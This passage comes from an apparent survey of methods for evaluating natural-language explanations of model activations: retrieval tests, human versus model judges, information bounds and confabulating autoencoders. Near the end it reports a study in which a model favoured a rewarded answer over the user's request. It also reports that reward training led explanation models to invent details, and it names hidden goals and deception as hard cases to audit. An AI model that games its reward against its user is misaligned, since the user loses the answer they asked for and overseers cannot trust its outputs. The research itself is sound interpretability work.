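*Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, tests whether attributions help a reader predict how a model summarises news. Predicting the exact summary is impractical because a model could summarise an article in countless ways, so the reader instead chose the target model's summary from five candidates. The other four were summaries by two different models, a human summary of the same article, and a human summary of an unrelated article.

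The reader, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text, first saw three articles with the target model's summaries. In one condition, the examples also included the sentences or phrases that had most influenced each summary. The reader then had to recognise the target model's summary of a new article.

On 200 test articles, the reader was right only 6.2% of the time without attributions, below the 20% expected by chance. It chose Llama-3's summary 84.5% of the time, apparently because of a bias toward fluent, detailed writing. With attributions, its accuracy was between 4.2% and 6.8%, depending on the format. On a separate set of 100 articles, removing Llama-3's summary raised accuracy to 32%, but the reader then chose the human summary most often.

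Unlike in an ordinary retrieval test, knowing the source doesn't help the reader in this lineup, because all but one of the candidates are about the same article. The explanations are for the example articles, not the new one, so they can help only if they reveal a general tendency of the target model. The attributions showed which content mattered, but the candidates differed mainly in style.

The experiment is weak evidence against attributions in general, because a reader with such a strong preference could hardly use any explanation. But it does show why the candidates have to be similar in quality. In a source lineup, the equivalent would be a reader who always picks the best-written text.

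### Where the two tests disagree

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which labels product reviews, uses only the star rating and labels a one-star review about a dead battery as negative. In a retrieval test, the reader has to find this review among ten reviews of different products. In a simulation test, the reader sees the review and predicts the model's label after each of two separate edits. One edit raises the rating to five stars, which changes the label to positive. The other replaces the complaint with praise but keeps the single star, so the label stays negative.

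| Explanation | Retrieval | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| "A one-star review. The battery died within a week." | Succeeds | No help, since the reader already has the review |
| "The model goes only by the star rating." | Fails, since this applies to all ten reviews | Succeeds on both edits |
| "The label is negative because the battery died." | Succeeds | Misleads the reader on both edits |
| "The single star decided the label, not the complaint about the battery." | Succeeds | Succeeds on both edits |

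Text inversion produces explanations like the first. The third is a convincing rationale that is true of the review but false of the model, and a retrieval test can't distinguish it from the fourth.

NLAs show a similar contrast in practice. Their descriptions let Lek and colleagues' reader pick the right continuation almost every time, but did not help CHIVE's predictor, who already had the conversation.

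A description of a feature can also score well in simulation but fail at retrieval. McCann found the label "plural nouns" on many features. Because simulation tests one feature at a time, this label might predict each feature's values well, but it would be useless for telling those features apart.

Some true descriptions do badly on both kinds of input-based test. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. They propose a separate score for such cases. They strengthen the feature while the model writes and measure how much this raises the probability that a language model reading the output assigns to the description. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones.

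### When to use each test

The choice depends mainly on what the explanation is for:

| Purpose of the explanation | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Describe the content of one activation | Retrieval with hard distractors |
| Describe when a feature is active | Detection and fuzzing, with texts from similar features among the wrong answers |
| Tell similar features apart | Retrieval with the descriptions as candidates |
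| Explain why a model gave an answer | Prediction of its answers to edited inputs |
| Help someone who can already read the conversation | Prediction, compared with a reader who has only the conversation |

A retrieval test can reuse stored texts and needs no new answers from the model. CHIVE has to run the model on every edited prompt, and the agent and judges cost about $1.90 per investigation on top of that. Some questions also can't be tested with a clean edit. For example, it is hard to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing much else in the prompt.

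Running both tests on the same explanations helps locate a problem. If an explanation does well in retrieval but doesn't improve predictions, it may be restating the input, or it may describe what is in the activation but not what the model does with it. To investigate, the tester can have readers predict the effects of edits from the input alone, the explanation alone, and both together. For a fair comparison, every reader should also get the model's original answer and a description of the edit.

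If the explanation alone works about as well as the input alone, and having both works no better, the explanation is probably a substitute for the input, though it could still save someone from reading a long conversation. If having both works clearly better, the explanation adds something the reader couldn't work out from the input. The tester should then repeat the comparison with another model's explanation of the same answer, as Mayne and colleagues did, because a good guess from that model may provide most of the improvement.

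## Comparison with human judgments

Many explanations are meant for people, but most readers in the experiments so far have been models. A tester can either ask people how good an explanation seems or have them do the retrieval task themselves.

### Ratings and forced choices

Participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) answered a typical rating question on a seven-point scale: "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" To answer accurately, they would have to know the system's reasons already, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg make this argument in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They conclude that ratings measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is, and should play no part in tests of faithfulness.

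The right answer in a forced choice doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the tester knows which input the explanation came from. Suppose a verbalizer described the bakery sentence as "News item about a family bakery opening a second shop". Someone who saw only this description might rate it highly, since it is clear and specific. In a lineup that included a passage about a shop opening, the same person would probably pick the wrong text. Showing raters the source would let them catch the error, but they still couldn't tell whether the activation encodes the content of a description.

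Ratings can also be a poor guide to how much an explanation helps. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) recounts a comparison of two decision-support systems. Users found one more helpful and trusted it more, but did significantly better with the other.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Each graph had highlighting that supposedly marked the part the AI had used. The highlighting overlapped with the part actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. They were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis, participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only in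 the group with fully correct explanations, so the ratings were uninformative when the explanations were flawed, which is when a tester most needs them.

There is some evidence, however, that more convincing explanations are also more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate models' explanations on six aspects, such as clarity, and found that higher ratings went with higher scores on a measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, and the comparison seems to be between models. Larger models may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, so the result doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is more faithful.

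A forced choice can have a right answer and still not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn from the highlights when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

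### Finding the word that doesn't belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) presents an early forced-choice test of interpretability. It studies topic models, which are statistical models that find groups of related words in a collection of documents. Researchers had usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that the topics made sense to people.

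In the word intrusion task, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just by being rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick "apple". If the topic is incoherent, people have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

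Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. Eight paid online workers did each task. For one topic, seven of the eight picked "taxis" as the intruder among words like "legislation" and "republican", although the model had placed "taxis" in that topic. The forced choice showed which word was the problem, whereas a rating might have shown only that people disliked the topic.

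A second task, topic intrusion, resembles the reversed retrieval format. The person sees a document's title and first few sentences alongside four topics, three that the model assigned to the document and one that it didn't, and picks the topic that doesn't belong. People agreed with the model on narrow subjects such as the dance Lindy Hop, but much less on the Wikipedia article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

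The models that predicted unseen text better tended to score worse in tests with people. The correlated topic model usually had the best predictions, but people found its intruders least often. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model finds related topics, so an intruder may come from a topic close to the one being shown. In that case, part of its low score reflects intruders that are harder to spot rather than less coherent topics.

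The result is still a reason for caution with NLAs, whose training rewards accurate reconstruction. The NLA with the better reconstruction score may not write the descriptions that people can use best.

### Separating active from inactive texts

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, apply the intruder idea to sparse autoencoder features, which they call latents. The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the intruder without a description of the feature. Four passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. In the four passages, markers show which tokens activate the feature. The intruder has markers on random tokens so that it looks the same.

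The human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. Their accuracy on 105 features from a small language model was 64%, compared with 20% by chance. It rose to 78% for the passages that activated a feature most strongly. Accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. The next table compares more models, using between 56 and 112 features. The embedding models did a related task, in which they compared new passages with active and inactive examples.

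| Reader | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |
| Embedding model, fine-tuned for the task | 0.78 |
| Embedding model, off the shelf | 0.42 |

The correlation between two human raters was 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five lineups. With 40 features, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.48 to 0.82.

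Scores can also correlate highly without matching. The two human raters usually found a feature more interpretable than Claude did. Claude could therefore help rank features, but its accuracy would underestimate theirs. Both raters are interpretability researchers, and other people might do worse.

The study tests features rather than explanations, but it suggests a useful baseline for explanations, which is how often people find the intruder from examples. If they find it 78% of the time from four examples but only 50% of the time from a written description, the description leaves out something that the examples show.

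### Crowdsourcing at a lower cost

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, paid online workers to evaluate descriptions of neurons in two image-recognition models. Earlier studies showed people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked how well a description fits them. In the first version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), the researchers object that this method measures only recall. For example, "dog" fits every top image of a neuron that responds only to dalmatians, but the neuron doesn't respond to most dogs.

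Their workers instead saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the described concept. The score is the correlation between these selections and the neuron's real activations. As in a forced-choice task, people answer a question about something they can see, and the tester compares their answers with the model.

#### Choosing which images to show

Labelling all 50,000 images for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap but may contain no examples of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to predict which images contain the concept. They mostly sampled the images expected to affect the correlation most, based on SigLIP's predictions and the neuron's activations, and drew the other 20% or so at random.

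Weighting each image by its probability under random sampling divided by its actual probability corrects for the bias in the sample. An image that was 20 times as likely to appear as it would be under random sampling counts for a twentieth as much. Biased sampling with this correction reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold.

#### Handling rater error

The workers' answers were wrong about 23% of the time. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three workers would still mark the concept as present in about 13% of the images that lack it. For a rare concept, these false positives would outnumber the real examples.

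Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the concept is present. With a prior probability π and an error rate of 23%, the odds after the workers have answered are

odds = π/(1 − π) × (0.77/0.23)^(yes answers − no answers).

If the prior probability is 5%, three yes answers raise it to 66%, but two yes answers and one no raise it only to 15%. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite yes. In the main study, SigLIP's guess for each image served as the prior. This method cut the number of ratings needed to about a third.

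The formula assumes workers make errors independently. If an image is ambiguous, they may all make the same mistake, so three yes answers are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

#### Cost and ranking

The study covered 100 neurons in each model and five description methods, giving 1,000 neuron-description pairs. It used 180 images per pair and three workers per image, and cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 to reach the same accuracy.

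The table gives the average correlation for each method, first with SigLIP's guesses as the prior and then with the same 5% prior for every image.

| Method | How it describes a neuron | SigLIP prior | 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Concepts that best predict the full range of activations (limited to one concept here) | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Concept that best matches the neuron, according to the image-text model CLIP | 0.146 | 0.098 |
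| INVERT | Class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | Language-model agent that runs experiments on images | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model's account of the top images | 0.104 | 0.085 |

The two methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think that the language-model methods rely too much on the top images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that these descriptions vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

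The winning method learns its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP's guesses in the scoring may favour that method. With the 5% prior, it still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant for either model. SigLIP also guided the choice of images in both cases. A tester who uses a model to reduce the number of human ratings should choose one that played no part in writing the explanations.

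### When a model can stand in for people

Even at these prices, testing every explanation with people is often impractical. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than their human study. The 2025 version reports that SigLIP and the workers ranked the methods in much the same order, but SigLIP's guesses had influenced some of the human scores, which made agreement more likely. A fair test of a model as a substitute for human raters needs human scores collected without any model's help.

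Ranking explanation methods is the least demanding use of an algorithm as a stand-in for people, because it only has to do better with the explanations that help people more. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) checks a trained algorithm in this way. In its user studies, each participant saw one kind of explanation, practised on 15 cases with feedback and then predicted 15 more without it. The algorithm did better with explanations that people could use than with ones they couldn't. To support a claim that people can identify the source 80% of the time, a stand-in's accuracy would also have to match theirs.

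There are four common reasons why a model and a person may get different results on the same lineup:

- **Background knowledge.** Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their documents because the task otherwise took too much encyclopedic knowledge. A language model has that knowledge, so it may solve lineups that most people can't. Crowd workers have the opposite problem: they may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require expertise. The human readers should know about as much as the people who will use the explanations.
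- **Patience with long text.** Ten candidates of 500 words take a person about 20 minutes to read, so 100 lineups would take more than 30 hours. Chang and colleagues showed only the beginning of each document for this reason. If people get shortened candidates, the model should get the same ones during validation.
- **Order bias.** People can favour certain positions too, not just models like the judge that filtered Denamganaï's distractors. Even with shuffled candidates, a reader who often picks by position loses accuracy.
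- **Preference for its own family's writing.** Suppose people identify the source 70% of the time from either of two verbalizers' descriptions, but a reader from the first verbalizer's family scores 85% with the first and 75% with the second. The 10-point gap comes from the reader. It could be a preference or a shared way of using words, but in both cases the stand-in would rank the methods wrongly.

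An embedding model avoids the last two problems, since it scores each candidate separately and generates no text. But Paulo and Belrose's off-the-shelf model matched human results poorly until they fine-tuned it, so an embedding model needs validation just as much.

### Validating the stand-in

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. People need to label only a modest subset of the data, but in the test's original form the same people have to label every item in that subset. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human answers for each and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if this replacement does not meaningfully lower agreement among the answers. About 100 items are often enough.

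These tests measure agreement between people and a model, which matters even when each lineup has a right answer. If people and the model each solve 80 of 100 lineups but their errors are unrelated, they will both succeed or both fail on only about 68. The model's average would match people's, but its results would be a poor guide to which explanations people can use.

For a retrieval test, the procedure could be:

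1. Decide whether the stand-in has to match people's accuracy or only their ranking of methods, and how large a difference is acceptable.
2. Draw about 100 lineups from different documents, covering every explanation method and level of difficulty. This is enough for a check of overall agreement, but separate conclusions about each method need more.
3. Add some lineups with borrowed explanations, so that people have a shuffled-evidence floor as well.
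4. Have at least three people answer each lineup independently. Don't reveal the right answers, because feedback could teach them the verbalizer's habits.
5. Give the model the same lineups and instructions, with the candidates in several orders.
6. Compare accuracy and normalised gain, then check whether the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Repeat the comparison for each method, level of difficulty and model family.
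7. Compute intervals by resampling both people and lineups, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* does.
8. Validate again after changing the reader, its prompt or the kind of text.

Looking at each person's results also helps. In Baer and colleagues' study, less accurate explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy equally. An average of 70% could similarly come from one group that solves nearly every lineup and another that is mostly guessing.

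A model whose accuracy differs from people's may still be a useful stand-in for them if the tester corrects for the difference. Suppose the model scores 84% on 1,000 lineups. On a random 100 of these, it scores 85% and a person scores 75%. The tester can then estimate that people would score 84 + (75 − 85), or 74%, on the full set.

However, the correction doesn't replace many human answers. If the model and the person get different results on 14 of the 100 lineups, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the human answers alone. The model saves a lot of human work only if it rarely differs from people on individual lineups.

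## What a retrieval score certifies

Suppose that in a careful retrieval test, readers beat the shuffled-evidence floor over enough independent lineups, and people did about as well as the language model. The explanations must then carry information about which inputs they came from, and a standard result from information theory gives the minimum amount.

### The Fano bound

A reader who faces N equally likely candidates starts out log₂ N bits short of knowing the answer. Suppose that after reading the explanation, the reader picks wrongly in a share e of lineups. Two things can still be uncertain. One is whether the pick is right, which accounts for at most H(e) bits. The other is which of the remaining N − 1 candidates is right if the pick is wrong, which accounts for at most log₂(N − 1) bits in a share e of cases. The explanation must have supplied the rest:

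information ≥ log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

Here H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the binary entropy, which is 0 when the reader is always right or always wrong and 1 when e is one half.

This is Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, survey how it is usually used to prove that a task is impossible with too little information. A tester can use it in reverse to conclude from the reader's success that enough information was present.

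In Chalnev's search through 1,000 activations, the top-1 accuracy was 95.7%, so e is 0.043 and the bound is

9.97 − 0.26 − 0.43 = 9.28 bits.

A test with 1,000 candidates can guarantee at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. The next table gives the guaranteed minimum for other results.

| Top-1 accuracy | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 bits | 2.3 bits | 4.0 bits |
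| 90% | 2.5 bits | 5.5 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 99% | 3.2 bits | 6.5 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 100% | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |

Picking the right answer half the time from 1,000 candidates guarantees more information than picking it 99% of the time from ten. A perfect score guarantees one more bit each time the pool doubles. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves a similar limit for estimates from samples. Without assumptions about the data, no reliable lower bound on the information shared by two variables can grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

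The bound assumes that the reader learns about the answer only from the explanation. If the lineup also hints at the answer, some of the bits come from the lineup. Chalnev's test avoids this problem because each of the 1,000 activations served in turn as the right answer in the same pool. Counting near misses as correct also weakens the guarantee, because the task then requires less information. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the inequality to guesses that only have to come within a set distance of the truth.

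### Information without meaning

These bits don't have to come from the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose a verbalizer labelled 1,000 activations with serial numbers from 0 to 999, and the reader had the matching list. The reader would always pick the right activation, and the bound would be 9.97 bits, but a label like "417" would explain nothing about its activation.

Denamganaï proves a general version of this point for reconstruction scores. Suppose the verbalizer replaced "lawsuit" with "wedding" and "wedding" with "lawsuit" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor reversed the swap before reading. The rebuilt vectors would be exactly the same as before. In symbols, let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, h the activation, and σ any rule for exchanging texts that can be undone. Then

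R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

Every score that depends only on the activation and its reconstruction is therefore the same after relabelling.

An outside reader doesn't know about the swap and would look for a wedding. Denamganaï's next proposition is that this reader scores the same on the relabelled descriptions as someone who read the original descriptions but misunderstood the words in the same way. If σ swapped each true claim with the false claim in a rival account, the reader would prefer the rival. If σ assigned texts at random, the reader would do no better than with an unrelated description. Even the highest reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a description is useful to a reader.

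The same argument applies to retrieval tests, such as Chalnev's, in which the candidates are activations and the co-trained reconstructor is the reader. The ranking depends only on the rebuilt vectors, so relabelling can't change it. An outside reader is safer, but it only exposes relabellings that affect its choice among the candidates. If the verbalizer swapped "March" with "May", a reader would still pick out the bakery text from unrelated ones.

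Denamganaï acknowledges that the proofs are about relabelled versions of one NLA. Among the NLAs that training produces, those that reconstruct better might still tend to be more useful to readers. Training also starts from English summaries and discourages large changes in style, which makes a wholesale relabelling unlikely.

The NLA that Zhang and Turner started on implausible descriptions shows that a milder version of the problem can occur in practice. They had Claude write false statements related to each text and used these for the first stage of training. The NLA then explained 33% of the variance in the activations, compared with 61% for one that started from ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap, but hardly any of the NLA's claims became plausible. Denamganaï notes that this NLA isn't a relabelling of the standard one, but takes the result as evidence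 that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select descriptions that readers can take at face value.

The false descriptions may have worked because they were not random. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when it invented everything else. For a passage about exercise machines that broke off mid-word, the NLA described a book about exercise for rehabilitation and quoted the unfinished word. Zhang and Turner measured reconstruction rather than retrieval, but a reader could easily match that description to the passage among unrelated texts. They used one small model and 20,000 documents, so the result may not hold for larger NLAs.

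### Provenance and truth

Denamganaï's distinction between provenance (which input an account came from) and truth is also useful here. The two are independent, as these accounts of the bakery sentence show:

| | True of the bakery sentence | False of the bakery sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the bakery sentence | "A bakery owner is suing a repair firm." | "A bakery owner is suing a landlord." |
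| Written from another text | "A local business is in a legal dispute." | "A football team won on penalties." |

In a lineup with unrelated distractors, the reader tries to work out which activation the explanation came from. The tester already knows this, because the tester chose the activation for the verbalizer to describe. People usually want to know whether the explanation is true, and an explanation in the top right cell would pass the test without being true.

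Šekrst and Geld compare retrieval among distractors to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick the suspect out, but the description doesn't establish what the suspect did on the night of the crime.

Checking only for truth isn't enough either, because "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï points out that if a test accepted any true account, an empty one would pass. Retrieval rewards specific explanations even when they are false, so a tester needs both retrieval and fact-checking.

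### High retrieval scores with mostly false claims

Lek and colleagues measured both for the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They ran the continuation test described earlier, and they also used a language-model judge to split each description into separate claims and check whether the text supported each one. The judge skipped predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation.

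| Released NLA | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description these claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

By the Fano bound, these continuation scores imply at least 3.0 to 3.2 bits of information. A correct topic could supply that much even if every name, number and quotation in the description were wrong. In one of their examples, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA's description gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These wrong names would still help a reader find the text about someone's real name.

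The continuation scores and the claim figures come from different texts, so they don't show how often a description with false claims led to a correct pick. "Unsupported" also doesn't always mean false, since the text may not show whether a claim is true. But at least three quarters of the checkable claims failed, so the continuation score can't measure accuracy.

#### A harder test of information

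A topic could explain the continuation scores, so Lek and colleagues also used the two-answer questions described earlier, such as who lent a book to whom. The reader sees either the text's own description or that of a closely related text with the other answer. There were 658 pairs of texts, from 12 datasets. The hard-negative separation is

ln [p(right answer | own description) / p(right answer | other text's description)].

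If the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 when given the text's own description and 0.2 when given the other one, the separation is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores zero.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and measured the separation during training. It rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the first stage to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, which shows that the descriptions came to include more than the topic.

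Most of the separation comes from the other text's description lowering the probability of the right answer, partly because the scale is logarithmic. Without a description, the reader gives each of the two answers a probability of one half, so the right description can raise the score by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a wrong description can lower it without limit. The imbalance therefore doesn't mean that the right descriptions were nearly useless.

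#### Information and confabulation rose together

Confabulation, the invention of false details, also increased during training. Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects into one index. The index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations don't establish a cause, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. But there is a plausible mechanism. The training reward depends only on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, so a false detail raises the reward if it moves the rebuilt vector closer. Dingeto's audit found small NLAs that relied on false words in this way.

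Results for other NLAs differ somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while they trained NLAs for Claude models. In Zhang and Turner's standard NLA for Qwen, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The studies used different models, training data and judges, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. None of the three studies found that training for reconstruction made ordinary descriptions more accurate.

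#### A different training reward

Lek and colleagues' own method, Flow-NLA, suggests that information and confabulation don't have to rise together. The standard reconstructor must output a single vector, so true information can fail to improve its output. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and the description correctly narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly northeast, a description that rules out north helps a lot.

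| Model | Right continuation, standard NLA | Right continuation, Flow-NLA | Bad claims, standard NLA | Bad claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 96.0% | 95.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported or contradicted claims for all three models, but its continuation scores were equal or slightly lower. Continuation scores alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer the more accurate method. Most of Flow-NLA's claims still failed the check, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that the text supports the claims.

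### Which claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from descriptions by Claude Opus 4.6's NLA. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or other details. Zhang and Turner cite figures of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually still related to the text.

The theme is the most reliable part of a description, and it is enough to identify the right text in most lineups of unrelated texts. A high score then seems to show that the details are accurate too, even though the reader didn't need them to choose the text.

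Repetition is another sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and repeated claims, and checking individual facts against the text. Repeated claims still need checking because a verbalizer could make the same mistake at every token.

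These findings cover only claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they didn't measure the accuracy of claims about what the model is thinking, which nobody can check by reading the text.

### The input as a ceiling

Suppose every claim about the text were true. The explanation would still tell someone who had already read the text nothing new about it. Denamganaï proves this for any fact Y that the text T settles. With h for the activation and Z for the description,

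I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y),

where I is the amount of information that one thing provides about another, and H(Y) is the total uncertainty about Y. The model computes the activation from the text, and the verbalizer sees only the activation. Each step can lose information about the text but can't add any. The proof assumes that the model's weights are independent of the conversation.

The input also determines which input an explanation came from, so a retrieval test with source texts as candidates can't show that an explanation adds information for someone who has the source. The explanation could still be useful, because the proposition limits how much information the explanation contains, not how easy that information is to use.

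The ceiling doesn't apply to facts about the model itself. An activation depends on the model's weights as well as the text, so it can reveal a tendency that fine-tuning introduced and the conversation doesn't show. In principle, someone who knew the weights could compute the activation from the text, but they would get the same unreadable numbers. A good verbalizer could be most valuable for describing such tendencies, but retrieval among source texts doesn't test whether it can.

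Even a perfect description of one activation may leave out the reason for the model's answer. Later layers also use activations from earlier positions, so the answer can depend on information that the described activation doesn't contain.

### Claims about the model's processing

To test a claim about processing, researchers have to change something and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey's team found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it would have made no difference.

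"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first phrase indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not favor the first phrase. The same is true of retrieval, since either phrase would be enough to pick out the right question.

#### Editing a description to steer the model

NLAs make such an intervention fairly easy to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse, where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

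In another experiment, the model's instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference between the original and edited descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word from the new description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its reward.

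Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but question whether it is a belief. The activation might instead represent the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and the same steering would work in either case. They seem right to question the word "belief". But for many purposes it is enough to know that the model's choice depends on information about the reward, and the experiment supports that.

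They also suggest using this procedure as a routine check. The tester edits a claim about processing and reconstructs a vector from each version. If the two vectors are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the tester steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The hardest cases are hidden goals and strategic deception, where nobody knows the truth about a production model and it may be unclear what behaviour to expect.

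#### Naming an influence without its effect

Sood tested a specific claim about processing, that outside pressure changed an answer. Each model answered a question once without pressure and once with it, for example after reading that most people in a survey had chosen option C. Sood counted the pressure as effective if the model switched to the suggested option. The NLA described an activation from the run with pressure, and Sood used a simple classifier to look for the relevant information in the wording of the description.

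As described earlier, the descriptions revealed the model's answers to survey questions almost perfectly, but hardly revealed whether the pressure had changed them. The classifier could also identify the suggested option, with an AUC of 0.81–0.92 where there was enough data to measure it. Even the little that the descriptions revealed about a change may have come from the answer itself, as these AUCs for detecting a change show:

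| Kind of pressure | Description | Model's answer alone | Linear probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| What most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions did no better than the answer alone, although the probe shows that the activations contained more information, especially for the second kind of pressure. In a separate dataset of stated opinions, the descriptions scored 0.83–0.92, but that dataset has only 32 distinct claims, and Sood suspects that similar wording made the task easier.

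A retrieval test would probably miss this problem. A description that named the suggested option and the model's answer would help a reader find the right prompt, but an investigator would still not know whether the pressure had changed that answer. Denamganaï's hint experiment showed a similar gap.

### When an explanation fails the test

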